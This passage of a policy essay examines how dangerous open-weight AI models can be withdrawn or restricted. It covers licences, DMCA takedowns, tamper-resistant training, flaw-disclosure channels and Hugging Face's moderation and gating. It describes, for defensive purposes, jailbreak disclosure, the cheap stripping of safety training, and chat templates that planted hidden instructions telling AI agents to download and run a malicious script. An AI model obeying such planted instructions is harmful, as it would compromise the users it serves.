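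| Early Gemma terms | Gemma | When Google believes that someone's use breaks the terms | To make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |

The people who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 already had permission under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft could not revoke that permission. The same is probably true of a model under the MIT licence, which gives the developer no procedure for withdrawing permission.

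The Llama licence looks much stronger. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, Meta can end the agreement for any breach, and a business would then have to delete the weights and its derivatives. The licence mentions no period for fixing a breach, so a company with Llama in its products could face serious disruption. It is less clear that Meta could make users delete derivatives, because Meta also accepts in the licence that users own the modifications they make, subject to its own ownership of the original.

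But even this clause isn't well suited to recalling a model found to be dangerous, because it requires only users who have broken the licence to delete their copies, and they are the least likely to comply. If Meta discovered a hidden security hole in one of its models, a hospital that had followed every term would have no duty under this clause to delete its copy.

OpenRAIL-M and the early Gemma terms come closer to letting a developer withdraw a model. Both ask holders to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, so a developer could publish a repaired model and remind everyone of the clause. Both also reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when it breaks the rules. A developer may be able to do this remotely for a model on its own servers, but not for a downloaded copy, because the weights contain no connection back to the developer. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released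 under OpenRAIL-M, and the licence made no visible difference to what happened after December 2023.

Meta has tried the legal route. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The full model was online within days, as two US senators complained in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Meta objected that people were sharing the model without permission; nobody had discovered a new danger in it.

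On 20 March a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository (a project's folder of files) that helped people download the model. According to GitHub's note on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, which consisted of the original and other users' copies.

However, American copyright law lets an uploader object to a takedown notice. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner goes to court. The uploader objected, arguing that copyright did not cover the material. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that GitHub restored it and that Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. That July, four months after the notice, Meta released Llama 2 openly.

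Meta may have decided that a lawsuit was pointless with so many copies in circulation. It may also have preferred not to ask a court whether copyright protects weights. Copyright normally covers works that people create, but an automated training process produces the weights, so the answer isn't obvious. If copyright does not apply, a licence may work only as a contract with the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the files over BitTorrent might never have agreed.

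Even if a court sided with the developer, the developer would still have to find out who has a copy. A holder might live in a country that ignores the ruling. Even a cooperative holder would have trouble proving that they had deleted every copy, since deleting the weights from one computer doesn't rule out a copy on another. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the alleged Chinese military use of Llama that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions on them.

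Licences may work better against people who upload in public under a known name. By May 2026 Meta had sent a legal notice to Heretic, a small open-source project, which then removed its Llama derivatives from all the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Nobody has fully disclosed the legal claims, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, so it is unclear which terms Meta relied on. The project could remove only its own pages. No developer seems to have used a licence to make unknown holders delete a model.

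A developer could write a licence that requires users to delete the model whenever the developer announces a serious danger. This would help with businesses that have lawyers and want to follow the rules, but many of them would probably act on a credible warning anyway. The clause would do little to stop people who want to use the model to make bombs or malware. Only the state could create a legal power to order a recall, and it would have the same problem finding the copies.

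### Weights that resist misuse or expire

If nobody can fix a model after its release, perhaps developers can build protection into the weights beforehand. Ordinary safeguards offer little such protection because they are cheap to remove. NTIA cites an estimate that removing the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 cost less than $200. Removing it from GLM-5.3, which is almost 60 times larger, cost about $1,200.

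Researchers have therefore tried to make models that are hard to retrain for harmful purposes. *Self-Destructing Models* by Henderson and colleagues (2023) was an early attempt. During training, they repeatedly simulated someone trying to teach the model an unwanted task, and adjusted the weights to make those attempts less successful. Their language model remained good at identifying people's professions from short biographies but was hard to retrain to identify their gender. The experiment showed that the method could work on a harmless task with a model that is tiny by today's standards.

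Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. Hostile retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, much more than earlier methods had withstood, did not give the models the missing knowledge. The filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. The researchers still recommended combining it with other defences.

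That is real progress, but a developer has to leave out the dangerous ability before training, and others may restore it once the weights are public. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, a model that works with DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on data about viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability "is far from final" when the weights are available. Leaving out an ability is also harder when it is part of what the developer is selling, as with GLM-5.3's skill at finding software flaws.

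NTIA wrote in 2024 that all such methods may work, but that technical understanding of how well was limited. The case of GLM-5.3 suggests that little had changed for the largest models by 2026.

Weights that expire would be closer to a real recall. The developer could set a date after which the model stops working, or require each copy to get regular permission to keep running. But weights are only numbers, so a program or chip has to enforce the limit, and with an ordinary open-weight release the user chooses both. A developer could instead distribute the model in a locked form that runs only on approved equipment, and could then switch copies off. Users would lose much of what makes open weights attractive, such as the freedom to examine and change the model and to keep using it if the developer goes out of business. GLM-5.3, Llama and Gemma have no such lock, and nobody can add one to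 the copies already in circulation.

### What a developer can still do

The developer's most useful remaining option is usually to issue a warning, which can be more credible than anyone else's because the developer is admitting a fault in its own product. How much a warning helps depends on the finding. Users will want to know about a hidden security hole, but a warning that a model is good at helping with crime might attract criminals, as the withdrawal of WizardLM-2 attracted people who hoped it was toxic. In that case, it may be better to tell defenders what to prepare for than to publicize exactly what the model can do.

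A developer who removes a model's weights has a reason to leave the model card up, because the card can warn people about what went wrong. Runway deleted everything, so aki0327 found an error message where the card could have mentioned abuse images. Correcting the original card won't change the cards on mirrors, as the surviving copy of WizardLM-2 shows, but people who look for the original would at least find the correction.

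A developer can also stop offering the model on its own servers, as Google did in AI Studio. This may matter most for very large models, which few people can run at home. If Z.ai stopped serving GLM-5.3, its customers would immediately lose access, though with some effort they could move to another inference host. The developer could ask other hosts to stop too, but OctoAI's response to Microsoft's withdrawal suggests that some hosts would refuse without evidence of actual harm.

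Helping evaluators takes a developer little effort and can prevent serious mistakes. The developer knows which settings bring out a model's full ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute badly underrated GLM-5.3 in its first run because of the settings it used. The developer also knows what was in the training data. When Civitai said it didn't know what Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on, a clear statement from Runway would have made that answer much harder to give.

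The developer has full control over its next model. It can clean the data, retrain the safeguards, choose a different licence or keep the weights private. LAION similarly cleaned its index. It worked with the Stanford researchers and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain to delete more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, and published the clean version in August 2024. Thiel praised the improvements and told reporters that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution. Runway had deleted its page for one of them the day before, but Civitai was still offering it.

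## Where a researcher can report a finding

A developer can act only on the findings it hears about. Suppose a researcher at a small university downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and finds that it gives good instructions for making a nerve agent. She could report this to about five places.

| Recipient | What it accepts | What it can do | Does it have to reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
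| The developer | Depends on the company; many exclude reports about a model's answers | Warn users, improve its next model | Usually not |
| The model hub | Complaints about any page on its site | Take down or gate the page | Its instructions don't promise a reply |
| A public evaluator | No well-known form for outsiders | Repeat the test, publish the result | No |
| A vulnerability coordinator or database | Software flaws, AI incidents or both | Pass the report on, publish a record | No |
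| The press | Whatever an editor finds newsworthy | Ask questions, draw attention | No |

No one who receives a researcher's report seems to be obliged to answer it. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but that is not a duty to reply to researchers.

The obvious first place to report a finding is the model's developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, examined how leading developers handle reports of jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had definite ways to report them. Meta and Google exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, which cover only problems like stolen data. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its own products, but these don't help someone running Gemma on a laptop.

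A researcher who has an address to write to may still get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI's safety address with evidence that the company's model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence.

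On Hugging Face, the researcher can report the model's page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide tells users to click "Report the repository", pick a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and describe the problem. The hub then opens a public discussion, so a researcher who explained how she got the nerve agent instructions would be publishing the method on the model's page. Hugging Face also receives private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told an organisation that the hub had flagged the organisation's page after getting one. The guide doesn't explain how to report a model privately.

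If the hub agrees with the researcher, it can take the model down. Copies will survive, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from hosting sites makes it harder to find and is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

A public evaluator such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could check a researcher's finding, and people would believe the evaluator more readily than a researcher they had never heard of. It is less clear how she would get the evaluator's attention. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and no public evaluator runs any of them. She would probably have to write to the evaluator directly, without knowing whether it would respond.

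Eight of the 12 systems take reports about any company's AI, but they accept different kinds of reports. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988, accepts reports of vulnerabilities. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accepts reports of security incidents, which must already have happened. The AI Vulnerability Database also accepts reports of hazards, meaning conditions that may lead to harm, so it is perhaps the best fit for an ability that nobody has yet misused. But it is a public catalogue, and adding an entry does not change the model. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous.

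The remaining option is to go to the press. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for hacking but left similar ones up, and the company didn't respond (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). David Evan Harris had more success when he asked Runway about Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stokel-Walker's article also names and links to several models that were still available, so anyone looking for one could use it as a guide.

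### How software disclosure works

Security researchers and software companies faced a similar problem decades ago and, after a long dispute, settled on a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately to the company and keeps quiet for a limited time, usually a few months, while the company fixes it. The company then releases an update, and someone publishes a notice telling users to install it. If the same flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact all of them.

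*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack on chatbots, which infers private information from indirect signs instead of reading it directly. The researchers reported it to 28 language model providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, and the researchers published in November. Some other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered despite reminders. The procedure only partly succeeded, but at least four companies had protected their users before attackers could read about the method.

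The researcher can still report the nerve agent finding privately, but most of the procedure after that no longer works. No fix can reach the copies already downloaded, and even a repaired version for new users would be hard to make. A software patch usually changes a few lines of code, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that quick repairs to a model, such as a little further training, are unreliable and sometimes only make the problem harder to detect. Retraining the model from scratch would be more reliable but is too expensive to do for every finding.

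There is also no list of users to send the public notice to, and people who run the model offline may never see an announcement on its page.

Updates also depend on self-interest. Most people have a reason to patch their browser because doing so protects them. But the likely victims of a nerve agent have probably never used the model. Zingg and colleagues explain that honest users don't make the public any safer by switching to a repaired version, since they weren't attacking anybody.

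Some definitions of "flaw" may exclude dangerous capabilities that a developer intended. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), an early proposal for adapting the software procedure, defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and advertised its scores, so much of what worried outside evaluators might not count as a flaw under this definition. Longpre and colleagues define flaws more broadly, to include anything that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, even an unwritten one.

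### Whether to publish

A researcher who finds a software flaw can reasonably publish once it is fixed. With open weights, she might wait forever for a fix, so she has to decide whether to publish while the model is still as dangerous as when she tested it.

The main argument against publishing a finding is that it helps attackers choose a model. Someone who wants help with a weapon has thousands to choose from, most of them useless for the purpose, and could use a careful evaluation to decide which to download. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out a method for testing safeguards, describes this risk as especially significant for open-weight models because nobody can patch them centrally. The harm might also spread to other models. Zingg and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks developed with access to one model's weights also worked on other models, including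 some unrelated ones.

But keeping quiet also does harm. An inference host deciding whether to offer a model, or a business deciding whether to build a product on it, needs to know what the model can do. Governments and security teams lose time to prepare. The developer has less reason to do better next time if no one else knows about the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a related complaint about closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical or biological weapons, but the testers must sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's covers even problems it has already fixed. Problems in open-weight models may never be fixed, so a rule against disclosing them until they are could keep them secret permanently.

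Keeping a finding secret also helps less if attackers already know it. Z.ai itself published GLM-5.3's hacking scores, so later evaluations of that ability gave criminals little information that wasn't already on the model card. Surprising findings are more dangerous to publish, but they are also the ones defenders most need to know.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* usefully distinguishes information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. By this standard, overall scores and broad categories of attack are usually safe to publish, but working prompts usually aren't. The success rates that evaluators published for GLM-5.3 were probably safe to publish.

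It is harder to decide how to report the nerve agent finding. Even without instructions, naming a model that is good at helping with nerve agents saves an attacker from testing fifty others. The researcher should probably tell governments, hubs and large inference hosts first, and give the public a more general account later. The choice is easier with hidden malicious behaviour, and she should warn users as soon as she is confident of the result.

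### One report for everyone affected

Most of this assumes that the researcher knows whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a system that would send reports to the right people. Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Testers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. If the problem is in the model's answers, the report should also give a figure for how often it occurs.

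Under the proposal, companies would also promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* lists some of the rules testers would follow in return, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy. This promise matters most for closed models, where looking for harmful answers can break the terms of service. Someone testing an MIT-licensed model on their own computer has less to fear, partly because they don't need an account that a company could ban.

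The more important part for open weights is a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone it might concern, including developers, model hubs, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. Since flaws often carry over from one system to another, a report about one model could help the developers of several. For an open-weight model, the center could reach hubs and inference hosts even if the developer ignored its messages. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that it would still be hard to list the companies that have built a model into their products without announcing it.

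On 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a free website where anyone can write a report about any general-purpose AI system. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and suggests recipients based on the answers. An early question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence can itself be a crime. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this.

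At launch, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. To reach any others, users had to download the report and send it themselves. Anthropic has also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies, but it covers Claude Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic can fix.

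FLARE-AI partly covers models whose developers don't respond, because a reporter can send the same report to CERT/CC, CISA or an incident database without waiting for the developer, but these bodies can't repair the model either. FLARE-AI also has gaps in the areas that matter most for open weights. Longpre and colleagues consulted Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, none of which is Chinese, though the best open-weight models are. They also left for future work the flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, so a report about GLM-5.3 would not automatically reach the people who had uploaded derivatives of it.

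### Why malware is easier

Reporting works much better when the danger is ordinary malware. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) describes a scan on 26 November 2026 of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of these contained files in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. The scan found malicious files in five repositories, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The number of victims is unknown, because one person can download a file several times and downloading these files was not enough to infect a computer.

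The malicious content was outside the weights. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two models with a trojan, a hidden program that let an attacker control the user's Windows computer. The trojan was stored after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models does not read. A few days later the account changed each model's chat template, a small program that prepares a conversation for the model, so that the model would begin every answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user copied and ran it. Another account, timdedid, had uploaded three models aimed at AI agents. If a message contained the words "What is", the template added a hidden instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

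All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November. By the following day Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy, and Faisal reports that the download count had reached 2,807. Disabling the repositories did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, compared hashes and found that one of the timdedid models was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another site for downloading models.

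Even when someone is clearly responsible for handling a report, they may not act quickly. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but Cornelißen notes that the scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many model files are larger.

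Still, nobody had to argue about whose job it was to act. Hugging Face's policy bans content that attempts to transmit malicious code and makes clear violations "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Although this is the company's own rule, it means that Hugging Face, which controls the page, has publicly accepted a duty to act. The decision is also easy, since no honest user needs a trojan in a language model. Düzgün also published a free tool that rebuilds a clean file without changing the weights. The people in danger are the ones who downloaded the files, so they will want to delete them once they know.

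GLM-5.3's hacking skill is part of its weights, and no tool can remove it without changing the rest of the model. Defenders want the same skill for finding flaws in their own software. Hugging Face's policy also bans models designed to break into systems, but Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily amount to designing it for that purpose. Before Hugging Face can act on a complaint about such a model, someone has to judge whether the skill's dangers outweigh its legitimate uses, and it is unclear who that should be.

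## How model hubs remove and restrict models

On Hugging Face, this judgement usually falls to the company's staff, because only they and the uploader can take down a model's page. The company's policy covers malware and sexual abuse material more clearly than lawful models with dangerous abilities.

### Why hubs became gatekeepers

Anyone with a web server can publish a model, but most people look for models on a few large sites. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. The researchers, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs to count downloads, including at most one per user per day. They found 2.2 billion between June 2020 and August 2025.

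Many people also download models from Hugging Face without visiting the site, using popular programming tools that fetch a model's files when a user types its name. If Hugging Face disables a model's page, those tools can no longer download the model.

A hub can also act fast. Düzgün reported five malicious repositories in November 2026, and Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day. A court or regulator would rarely act that fast. If the uploader won't cooperate, the hub may be the only party that can stop downloads from the model's page within hours.

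### What Hugging Face's policy covers

Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that models are harder to moderate than static content because the company has to foresee the harm people could do with them. The new policy made consent a core value, both for what users see and for how models represent people. The company also preferred to let users and uploaders settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

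The current version of the policy, dated 10 April 2025, bans sexual content that involves minors or was created without explicit consent, and content that is unlawful, defamatory, fraudulent or intentionally deceptive. The ban on malware extends to content that attempts to "generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy also forbids cryptomining, filling repositories with irrelevant data, and offering rewards for likes.

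Before uploading, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that someone could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas (2026). ConductAtlas labels this as a duty on Australian users, although the sentence it quotes names no country. It also leaves "appropriate steps" undefined, so they might mean filtering the training data, testing the model or just adding a warning to the model card.

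Finally, the company reserves the right to moderate machine-learning content that the listed bans don't clearly cover. ConductAtlas points out that this clause defines no criteria, process or notice for these decisions.

Suppose the university researcher from the previous section asks Hugging Face to remove the model that gives good instructions for making a nerve agent. Publishing the model is probably legal in most places, and nobody designed it to break into computers. The uploader's duty might apply if "pro-terror material" includes instructions for an attack, but a chemistry answer that mentions no cause or target is harder to classify. Hugging Face's staff would probably have to rely on the clause that has no criteria.

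GLM-5.3 is an even harder case. If Hugging Face's ban on content that "attempts to" generate malicious code covers every model able to write malware, the site would have to remove most good coding models. If the ban covers only models built to write malware, GLM-5.3 probably stays, because Z.ai can say it trained the model to help defenders. Hugging Face has kept the original up, and in October 2026 it removed a derivative advertised for attacks, which fits the narrower reading.

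GitHub's rules on AI tools are more explicit about how to judge intent. They cover projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" a forbidden use, and GitHub considers the context, including how the owner has configured and marketed the project. But this rule applies to sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda and sexual images of people without their consent, so it wouldn't settle what to do about a general-purpose model that is dangerous because it is so capable.

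Hugging Face can remove either model, but its policy doesn't clearly require it to. The policy also doesn't set a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to host, or specify whose test results would count as proof. Two staff members could therefore read the same evaluation and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

### How a takedown works

People can report a model with the public report button. They can also email a complaint to a safety address, as the company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told journalists in July 2025. Email would suit the nerve agent researcher better than the public button.

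The staff may first ask the uploader to fix the problem. In one case, no-mad told the owner of a Space, an app that runs on the hub, that several people had complained about what users were uploading. In the same message, no-mad asked the owner to add guardrails and consider not storing every picture the app produced, and warned that the hub might have to act if nothing changed. This approach makes sense for an app because the owner controls how it runs. The uploader of a model can rewrite the model card or add gating, but cannot put guardrails on copies that other people run at home.

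If a request isn't enough, the hub has several measures to choose from, and the uploader can take some of them too.

| Measure | Who normally takes it | Effect on someone looking for the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | Uploader | They get a warning about violent or sexual content |
| Unranking | Hub | They are less likely to come across the model |
| Gating | Uploader | They must share contact details and may have to wait for approval |
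| Takedown | Hub or uploader | They cannot download the model from that page |
| Account suspension | Hub | They may still find copies under other accounts |

An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to Hugging Face. If that fails, the EU's Digital Services Act lets them take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body. ConductAtlas quotes Hugging Face promising to take part in good faith.

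The copyright procedure is more definite and resembles GitHub's. If the uploader objects to a notice, the copyright owner has 14 US business days to take legal action. There is no similar timetable for reports of dangerous models.

These measures can also miss copies on the hub itself. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company will try to delete the content in a user's repositories within 90 days of the user closing their account, but will not delete copies that other users have made. Under the same terms, anyone who makes a repository public gives every other user a permanent, irrevocable licence to copy and adapt the content through the hub. An uploader can therefore delete their own page but has little claim on other users' copies.

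### What gating can and cannot do

New models on Hugging Face are open by default, but the uploader can turn on gating, which requires anyone who wants the files to log in and agree to share their username and email address. The uploader can also ask for other information, such as a company, country or intended use, and add a box that users must tick to accept a condition.

Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes two forms of approval. Under automatic approval, the default, users get access as soon as they provide the requested details. Under manual approval, the uploader accepts or rejects each request, either by hand or with a program that applies the uploader's own rules. Meta used manual approval when it released Llama 2. Users applied on Meta's website, and Meta then approved their Hugging Face accounts. Under either form, the uploader can later withdraw a user's access, but this only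 stops further downloads.

Automatic approval does almost nothing to keep out criminals, who can open an account with a new email address and tick the required boxes. Manual approval works better if the uploader checks who the applicants are, but checking takes time, and a popular model could attract thousands of requests a day.

The list of users may be the most valuable part of gating. An uploader can download a file with each applicant's username, email address, status and time of request. If the developer of a gated model later discovered a security hole, it could email every applicant the same day, whereas the developer of an ungated model would have only a scrambled download log.

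Gating only restricts downloads from one page. Anyone the uploader has approved can upload the same weights to their own page without gating it. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user complained about waiting a long time for access to some of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Another user suggested looking for ungated copies, such as those uploaded by unsloth. These copies may be legal, since Meta's licence lets people redistribute Llama under certain conditions. But people who download them bypass Meta's gate, so Meta doesn't get their contact details.

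Gating has become more common, though it is still rare. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had annotators study 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Gated models accounted for none of these downloads up to 2022 and about 3.6% in 2025, largely because of major families such as Llama. Models that only required users to accept conditions fell from 3.3% of downloads in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025, while those that also required users to provide information reached 1.2%. The total for gated models excludes downloads of ungated Llama copies, which count as downloads of open models.

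### Decisions on record

An early case was GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He let bots that used the model post on the board, and in June 2022 he uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company first disabled the tool for trying the model in a browser but left the model available for download. Within days, under public pressure and after researchers argued about whether anyone should host such a model, Hugging Face blocked downloads too. Hugging Face rewrote its policy a year later.

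The following year, Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported this, based on research by Michael Veale of University College London and Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. A singing voice model of either man could be used for satire or deception, so a difference in danger seems unlikely to explain the different treatment. A few weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China's government was blocking the site, so such removals did not keep it available in China, if that was their purpose.

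The largest case on record began in 2025, when another hub, Civitai, banned models that imitate real people, which it had long hosted. Some users had saved the models and moved them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 that July. Most were LoRAs, small files that adjust a larger image or video model so that it produces a particular person. Someone had also built a public search tool for the archived models, so people who had used them on Civitai could easily find them again.

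Hugging Face's policy did not clearly cover all the nonconsensual models of real people on its site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* notes that the policy did not explicitly ban recreating a real person's likeness, and that such a model produces sexual images only if someone uses it that way. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of files whose names openly offered pornographic images of particular celebrities. One, meant to produce a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been online for almost five months.

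More than a week after 404 Media's article, the models were still online. Transformer then sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. The company removed some but left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. It did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the archive, and Transformer soon found many more such models on their accounts. Tousignant replied that the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and encouraged people to report it. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for such models itself.

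This case is more worrying than the removal of the Xi models because it required no difficult judgement. The policy banned the explicit models, journalists had supplied a list, and deleting a page takes moments. The company may have had too few moderators, or it may have wanted to examine each file separately, but either way a clearer rule would not have been enough. According to the *Hugging Face* page from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, users have also reportedly uploaded models that can generate non-consensual material, although the company states that it removes models that breach its policies.

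### How much a takedown achieves

Suppose hubs try to remove 500 copies of a dangerous model, and each copy has a 99% chance of removal, which is much better than Hugging Face managed with Transformer's list. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of removing every copy is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and on average five copies would remain. For a 50% chance of removing them all, the hubs would need a success rate of about 99.86% for each copy.

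The assumption that copies are removed independently is probably false. If a hub searches by hash and misses one compressed copy, it is likely to miss other compressed copies too. A single decision by one hub might also remove or spare hundreds of copies at once. If removals are linked in these ways, the chance of removing every copy could be anywhere from zero to 99%, even though each copy still has a 99% chance of removal and an average of five copies still survive.

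A takedown does little against a single determined attacker. Someone trying to make a nerve agent needs only one copy of the model, so five copies are as good as 500. They may also have downloaded it before the removals began.

Deepfakes are different because the harm grows with the number of people who make them. Many of these people are curious or malicious but not very persistent, and will use whatever comes up first in a search. If hubs remove 495 of 500 copies, some users will find the remaining five but others will give up, so the number of victims could fall a lot even though the model is still available. The order of removal also matters, since a few pages usually get most of the downloads.

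New copies keep appearing, so the speed of removal also matters. If people upload two copies a week and the hub takes ten days to remove each one, about three will be online at any time on average, and the model could stay available all year even though the hub eventually removes every copy. If removal takes one day, the average falls to about 0.3, and on most days someone searching the hub would find none.

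Removing a model achieves little if the hub leaves new copies alone, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway deleted its page for the model in August 2024. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues ranked the models added to Hugging Face over the following year by downloads, and two re-uploaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth. Together they had 3.5% of the downloads, more than DeepSeek-R1, the most popular single model on the list. Some of those downloads will have come from programs that fetch the model automatically, but people clearly still wanted the model after the original page was gone.

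The developer deleted this model, so the case isn't evidence that a hub's own takedown would fail. Hugging Face could have removed both copies, which had the model's name in their titles.

### Objections to relying on hubs

Hugging Face's terms let it remove content at any time, "at our sole discretion", if it has a concern. Many people dislike a private company deciding which models the public may download. The policy could hurt safety researchers, who sometimes publish deliberately unsafe models so that others can study them. Uploaders can appeal and can publish elsewhere, but publishing elsewhere helps less the more people depend on the hub. Takedowns of harmful models also rely on that dependence, so the more effective they are, the more a mistaken removal hurts an uploader.

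Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives, which lets outsiders see who is asking for removals. Decisions that its own staff initiate don't necessarily produce a notice. If the company also published its reasons for those decisions, people could at least check whether it treated similar models alike.

The Xi case and the deepfake models suggest that it often doesn't. Part of the problem is size. One full-time moderator would need about 30 years to spend one minute on each of the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned. But the 2,875 models that Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied accounted for almost half of all downloads over five years, and a small team could review each model before or soon after it becomes that popular. This would do most to reduce harms that depend on casual use, but it could still miss an obscure model that one attacker wants.

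Uneven enforcement isn't a good reason to stop removing models. A hub that takes down half of the deepfake models still protects some victims. Uneven enforcement does more damage when it follows a pattern, for example if the hub acts quickly for governments but slowly for private people who complain about images of themselves.

Governments may target a large hub because, if most people get their models from one company, an official who wants a model removed has to persuade only that company. If the removal procedure has no criteria, an official who objects to songs that mock a president can more easily claim to be worried about nerve agents.

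Hubs could block a model only in the country that objects to it, which would leave it available to everyone else. Hugging Face already lets the uploader of a gated model exclude users in the EU, whom it identifies by their IP address. Such a block is easy to get around, and if a model is dangerous everywhere, blocking it in one country would protect very few people.

Another objection is that strict hubs drive models to laxer ones. After Civitai's ban, some of the banned models moved to Hugging Face, which has far more visitors. Banned models could also end up on peer-to-peer networks, which have no moderators. But models lose some users with each move, because old links break and the new site may be harder to use. A few people moved much of the Civitai archive, and one search tool made it easy to browse. If Hugging Face had suspended those few accounts in the first week, Civitai's ban might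 have worked much better.

### What Nvidia's purchase may change

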